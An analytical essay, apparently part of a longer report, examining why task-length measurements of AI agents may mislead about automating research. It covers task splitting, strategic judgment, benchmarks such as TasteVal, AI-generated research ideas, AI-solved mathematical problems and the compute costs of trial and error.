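In the illustrative distribution, 26 hours go into bounded tasks that take more than a day. If people could split these into short tasks with little effort, agents could do more of the work without getting better at long tasks.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra argues that longer tasks are easier to divide. Several people couldn't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has separate parts, but they keep affecting each other. A month of work divides more naturally, and a project that takes years of labor nearly always goes to a team. Cotra suggests that many large software projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making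 progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing the others.

Greenblatt found some support for this in early 2026. He estimated that the best public models already had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need no new ideas. In his own trials, agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two software projects, after he spent an hour or two writing instructions. The agents could write tests and keep improving the program until it passed, so they could recover from most of their mistakes. However, the code was of low quality, and the agents needed occasional reminders about priorities.

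A commenter replied that these projects might not be long tasks in the relevant sense. The commenter imagined a project with an unlimited supply of people who could each work on it for only a few days. If they had to rebuild an existing program that came with tests, each newcomer could pick a failing test, look up how the original program behaved, fix the problem and leave. A project that might take one person a year could then be done by people who each stayed only a few days. The commenter expected such a team to make many mistakes that the tests didn't cover and to write code that was hard to maintain, much as AI agents do.

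Greenblatt largely agreed, but added that the labor has to be limited, perhaps to 100 times what the project would normally need, because otherwise almost any project might count as divisible. He also thought that agents able to do week-long pieces of a divided project could speed up AI research a lot, even if they couldn't do most week-long tasks that are hard to divide. Agents may be better suited than people to working this way, since they can quickly read a long record of what others have done.

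Splitting the project into pieces also takes time. Cotra guesses that it might take two months to split a six-month project into pieces that people could complete without understanding the whole. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, and two months is about 330. If agents save 13% of the labor on each piece, as in the three-hour example, they save 130 hours, which is 200 fewer than the team spent on splitting. If they save 35%, because researchers can fix half of the agents' failures, the 350 hours saved barely exceed the time spent on splitting. The team would have done some of that planning anyway, so splitting probably adds fewer than 330 hours.

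The 330 hours of splitting are also long-horizon work, so even if the other 1,000 hours were split entirely into short tasks, those tasks would make up only 75% of the project's labor. Agents might take over the splitting as well, but they would need to be able to handle long tasks.

Some errors also appear only when the pieces are combined. If one piece in a hundred has a fault that its own tests miss, a project of 333 three-hour pieces will contain about three such faults on average, and finding them may require knowledge of the whole system. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend the same code, finds that quality problems accumulate. A team that hands out short tasks may therefore need more and more time for repairs as the project grows.

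AI research is generally harder to divide than software with a complete set of tests. Greenblatt thinks only a small part of the research at AI companies is as easy to check as his software projects, because the experiments are expensive or because someone needs good judgment to choose and interpret them. Building infrastructure and making programs more efficient are closer to his projects in this respect. He gave his agents an AI research task in which they had to improve something that people had already optimized well, and they made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding promising ideas and deciding how much effort each deserved.

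Splitting longer tasks would have a limited effect in the illustrative example, even if it took no extra work and was done perfectly. If all 26 hours of longer tasks became three-hour tasks, the work that AI finishes at workplace success rates would rise from 32 hours to 39. Splitting would not change the 20 hours of work outside any bounded task.

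## Where task-length measurements mislead about research strategy

People spend those 20 hours deciding what to study, which results to believe and when to stop. These decisions can matter far more than their fifth of the labor suggests. AI could do the other 80 hours of work while people still steered the research, but it would be steering the research itself if it did only those 20.

### A few hours decide what the rest are worth

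Suppose a team has 1,000 hours for a project. It spends 20 of them choosing one of five directions and the other 980 on short tasks within that direction, so its short-horizon share is 98%. One direction is worth 100 units of value, and the other four are worth 10 each. A team that chose at random would average 28. A team with good enough judgment to choose the best direction three times in five would average 64, more than twice as much, from the same 980 hours of short tasks.

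The choice of direction matters more when the directions differ more in value. If all five were worth between 90 and 100, the team could pick one at random and lose at most a tenth of the best one's value. Nobody has measured how much the options at an AI company differ in value, although most of Owen's interviewees thought that a poor choice of topic could waste a whole project.

Labor measurements also can't show who makes the choice. An AI that did only the 20 hours of choosing would account for 2% of the labor, so evaluators have to ask directly about the decisions. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR assessment of agents inside four frontier AI companies, which found no evidence that any company relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. OpenAI likewise says people still set its priorities.

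### Choices that nobody can score yet

Choosing a research direction would count as a short task in a timed suite, but suites usually have to leave such choices out because their results come too late. Even a late score may be unreliable, because a good choice can fail through bad luck. Teams also rarely pursue the directions they rejected, so they seldom learn whether one of them would have been better.

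This makes strategic judgment hard to measure in people, let alone in AI. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell whether a researcher makes the right call 60% of the time or is guessing. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs almost 200 yes-or-no decisions with known outcomes. An agent can attempt 200 bug fixes in an afternoon, but a research director who makes four big decisions a year would need nearly 50 years to make that many.

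Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals may change during a long project, and that the people working on it may disagree at the end about whether it went well. Employers have the same trouble judging their own staff.

### Someone has to pose the task

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to check whether a result still holds after duplicates are removed from the test data. A skilled person could do the check in an hour, but she thought of it only because she had worked with the data for three weeks and noticed two answers that looked too similar. A log of delegated tasks would include only the hour-long check, not the weeks of work that led her to request it.

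Benchmarks also leave out the work of finding and setting up a problem. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate that each task in *TasteVal*, the benchmark on which Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human experts, took 30 hours on average to design and build. Before the model started a task, someone had already found a problem with plenty of room for improvement, made sure that nobody could look up the answer, and written a program to score the results.

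Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models without a clear measure of success, by withholding the scoring program and validation data on four of their eight tasks and telling the models only that a hidden score existed. They measure efficiency as the computing time the best expert needs to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needs. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Having a clear measure of success therefore had about the same effect as doubling the computing time.

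With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency Opus 5.0 retained runs from 19% to 104%. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts had the scoring program. The models made up for some of what was missing by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often built them from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score poorly. So AI can already do part of the work of posing a task, although a person chose the problem in this experiment.

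### Looking under the streetlight

Epoch AI uses the word "streetlighting" for extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Evaluators choose tasks that a program can score, which leaves out most strategic work. Two other effects make the problem worse over time.

One reason task-length measurements can mislead is that developers train AI on the same kinds of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of the tasks in METR's HCAST collection are public, and that most of the tasks between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours long are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A company could raise its models' measured horizons by training them on more such tasks. The author doesn't accuse any company of doing this for the sake of the chart, since companies have commercial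 reasons to train for these skills anyway, but the effect on the measurement is the same whatever the motive.

Task-length measurements can also mislead because the bottleneck moves as AI improves. A writer at Epoch AI gives the example of the organization's podcast, for which staff prepare questions in advance. If Claude learns to write better questions than they do, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the conversation, which nobody had thought of as a separate skill. Similarly, as AI takes over more of the research work that can be scored, progress depends more on work that nobody scores. Benchmark scores can then keep rising while becoming a worse guide to how fast the research as a whole can go.

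### How AI's research ideas turn out

Coming up with a research idea is a short task, and reviewers can rate the idea on the spot. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, showed how misleading such a rating can be. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave 24 of them an AI idea and 19 a human one. The participants spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table shows average scores out of 10:

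| | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and ended up slightly behind, though the final difference could be due to chance. The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. Later reviewers could see whether it had, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those rated most exciting at first even tended to score lower on excitement afterwards.

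An evaluator who scored the ideas immediately would have rated AI's ideas higher, but that advantage disappeared after about 100 hours of work on them. The study is weak evidence about how good AI's ideas are now, because the model dates from 2024 and all the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models. Its finding about early ratings is less dated, because it concerns the reviewers rather than the model.

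Two experiments from the fall of 2026 tested newer models. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. It then compared the proposals with papers that people published in the same areas in 2026. The proposals covered the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers covered one another's ideas. The agents often found the same problems as human researchers but seldom proposed the same concrete approaches.

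This test measures how closely an AI's ideas resemble what people did next, so an AI with better ideas than everyone else would do badly on it. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were mostly weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. The comparison favors people somewhat, because the human ideas had already been tried and had worked well enough to be written up, and because the six models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The experts were also rating untried proposals, and Si and colleagues' results are a reason not to trust such ratings too much.

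Kanke avoided that last problem by running every proposed experiment. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each read seven new papers on language processing. Working alone or as a team, they proposed five small experiments per paper, predicted the outcomes and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they seemed. Other agents then attempted all 415, including those ranked last. AI auditors judged 194 (47%) to be sound, valuable and new.

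The models' top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. So these models can propose many worthwhile experiments, but they haven't been shown to be good at choosing among them. Seven papers are a small sample, however, and two of the three auditors ran on models that were also in the test.

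Deciding which results to believe is another part of research strategy. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the most successful experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. They found none in the experts' submissions either, of which 72% combined published methods and 20% only tuned one. The test may therefore leave little room for invention.

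### Predicting which idea will work

AI does better at predicting which of two ideas will score higher. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of methods that conference papers had compared on the same benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without this training did no better than chance.

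For comparison, specialists judged 45 of the pairs, with five voting on each. They got 22 right, and the AI system got 29. The difference is small, but the specialists did no better than chance at predicting results in their own field. If people's foresight is this poor, AI doesn't need very good judgment to match it. However, the specialists had only about nine minutes per pair and couldn't run a small test first, as they could in their own work.

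The system was also right on 21 of 33 unpublished comparisons from Si and colleagues' study. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the skill carries over to new ideas.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with special training can match or beat frontier models at predicting which research ideas will succeed, but it doesn't establish how much this would help in choosing ideas for real projects. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) comes closer to establishing that. It used more than 2,600 records of experiments that had taken over 171,000 GPU-hours. For agents with a fixed budget of experiments, the best improvement was 15.8% larger when the models could draw on lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting, and 11.6%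 larger when the lessons came from other settings.

Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. The models' accuracy was about halfway between that of a naive forecaster, who guesses that each experiment will score the same as the last one, and the maximum that random variation between runs allows.

In all these tests, someone had already decided what to measure. A model that can predict which of two methods will score higher on a safety benchmark could save a team months of work, but it might still be unable to judge whether the benchmark measures safety.

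### Problems that have no human time

Measuring tasks by human time can also make AI look weaker than it is. METR bases a task's length on how long it takes the people who finish it, so a problem nobody has solved has no measured length. Yet in October 2026, AI solved a problem that had been open for 27 years.

The problem concerns 3-SAT, in which a computer has to determine whether a long logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of conditions, each involving three variables, and n variables can be set to true or false in 2ⁿ ways. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains how OpenAI's result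 refutes the hypothesis. The exponent in the number of steps OpenAI's algorithm takes grows in proportion to n × log log n / √(log n). Since log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn, however small c is.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. According to the Chinese news article 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), the paper states that Claude found the core algorithm without human intervention.

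Suppose a person would have needed ten working years, or 20,000 hours, to find the refutation. This number is invented, as any number here would have to be. METR's curve for GPT-5.6 Sol, with its strictest horizon of 11.3 hours and a slope of 0.6, gives a 0.15% chance of success on a task of that length. If briefing and checking took ten hours, delegating would still save time on average, because it would do so at any success rate above 0.05%.

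Checking can be this quick because both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. People then mainly need to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. A very low success rate can be good enough for this kind of work, so an 11-hour horizon is a poor guide to which mathematical problems are worth giving to AI.

The successes also don't show how often AI solves such problems. OpenAI released 712 mathematics papers on October 6, 2026, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems its models tried and failed to solve. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow notes that P versus NP, the field's most famous question, is still open. He believes it needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But he also admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from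 even filling in the details of his proofs, and he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

The number of years a problem has been open does not measure how long a task it is to solve. Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, was open from 1946 until OpenAI's AI disproved it in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos then solved it too, with what an Anthropic engineer called a "cute, simple proof". A mathematician may need only days to write out a simple proof, but finding this one took 80 years because nobody had the right idea.

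In these cases people had already done much of the strategic work. Impagliazzo and Paturi stated a precise hypothesis, and other researchers showed how many results depended on it, so AI didn't have to discover that settling it would matter. Few questions in AI research are both this important and this precisely stated.

People also have to work out what a new result means before they can decide what to do next. The website that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof, but had no intuition to offer when his adviser asked for it. Lean can do this checking but can't provide the understanding, though Fortnow points out that researchers can now ask AI for help when they get stuck.

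### Trying everything instead of choosing

Researchers need foresight largely because their time is scarce. According to Scientific American, most serious mathematicians would never attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, because they consider it a waste of time. An AI company can let a model attempt such a problem anyway.

In August 2026 Anthropic described such an attempt. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound in the same area. (A proof of the hypothesis itself, also found with AI, followed in November.)

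An idea with a one in 200 chance of working isn't worth a month of a mathematician's time. But with 650 independent ideas of that quality, there is a 96% chance that at least one works. Likewise, if AI cut the human time for each of the invented team's five directions from 980 hours to 196, the team could try all five in the same 980 hours and keep the best. It would then always get the direction worth 100, even with no skill at choosing between them in advance.

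This works only if the team can recognize the best direction once it has tried it, and only if the ideas really differ. AI ideas may not differ enough. When Zhong and colleagues made their groups of agents up to 17 times larger, the match with human research leveled off well below the human level. In Kanke's experiment, all eight of the single agents and teams that used the four larger models wrote down the same check first for one of the papers. Running a thousand proposals adds little if they are all variations on the same twenty ideas.

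### When one trial costs millions

A more serious objection is that experiments in large-scale AI research cost too much to run indiscriminately. AI makes the labor cheaper, but the experiments still need chips. Kanke could run all 415 experiments because each was limited to 45 minutes on one GPU. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn use, 650 trials of that size would cost about $1,200. A training run on 10,000 GPUs for 30 days would cost $18 million. Running 650 of those would cost $11.7 billion, which is more than You's estimate of Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

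Companies can get around part of this by testing ideas on small models first. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which five would work at full scale. If small tests pass 80% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones, about 14 ideas pass, and four of these are good. The tests replace most of the foresight the team would otherwise have needed. But running all 14 at full scale would still cost about $250 million, and the team would already have discarded one good idea. The team needs less judgment when small tests predict large runs more accurately, but some problems appear only at full scale.

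AI might also learn to predict the results of large runs, as it has begun to do for small ones. It would have much less to learn from, because companies do few runs of that size and rarely publish the ones that fail. TasteVal can't show whether AI has this skill, because each of its tasks uses a single GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that frontier research is done at a far larger scale.

Trial and error can therefore replace much of the judgment in work such as speeding up code, where a test takes minutes, but it can replace much less of the judgment in decisions about large training runs. If the team can afford only three of the 14 full-scale runs, someone still has to choose which three, and the team will never find out how the other 11 would have gone.
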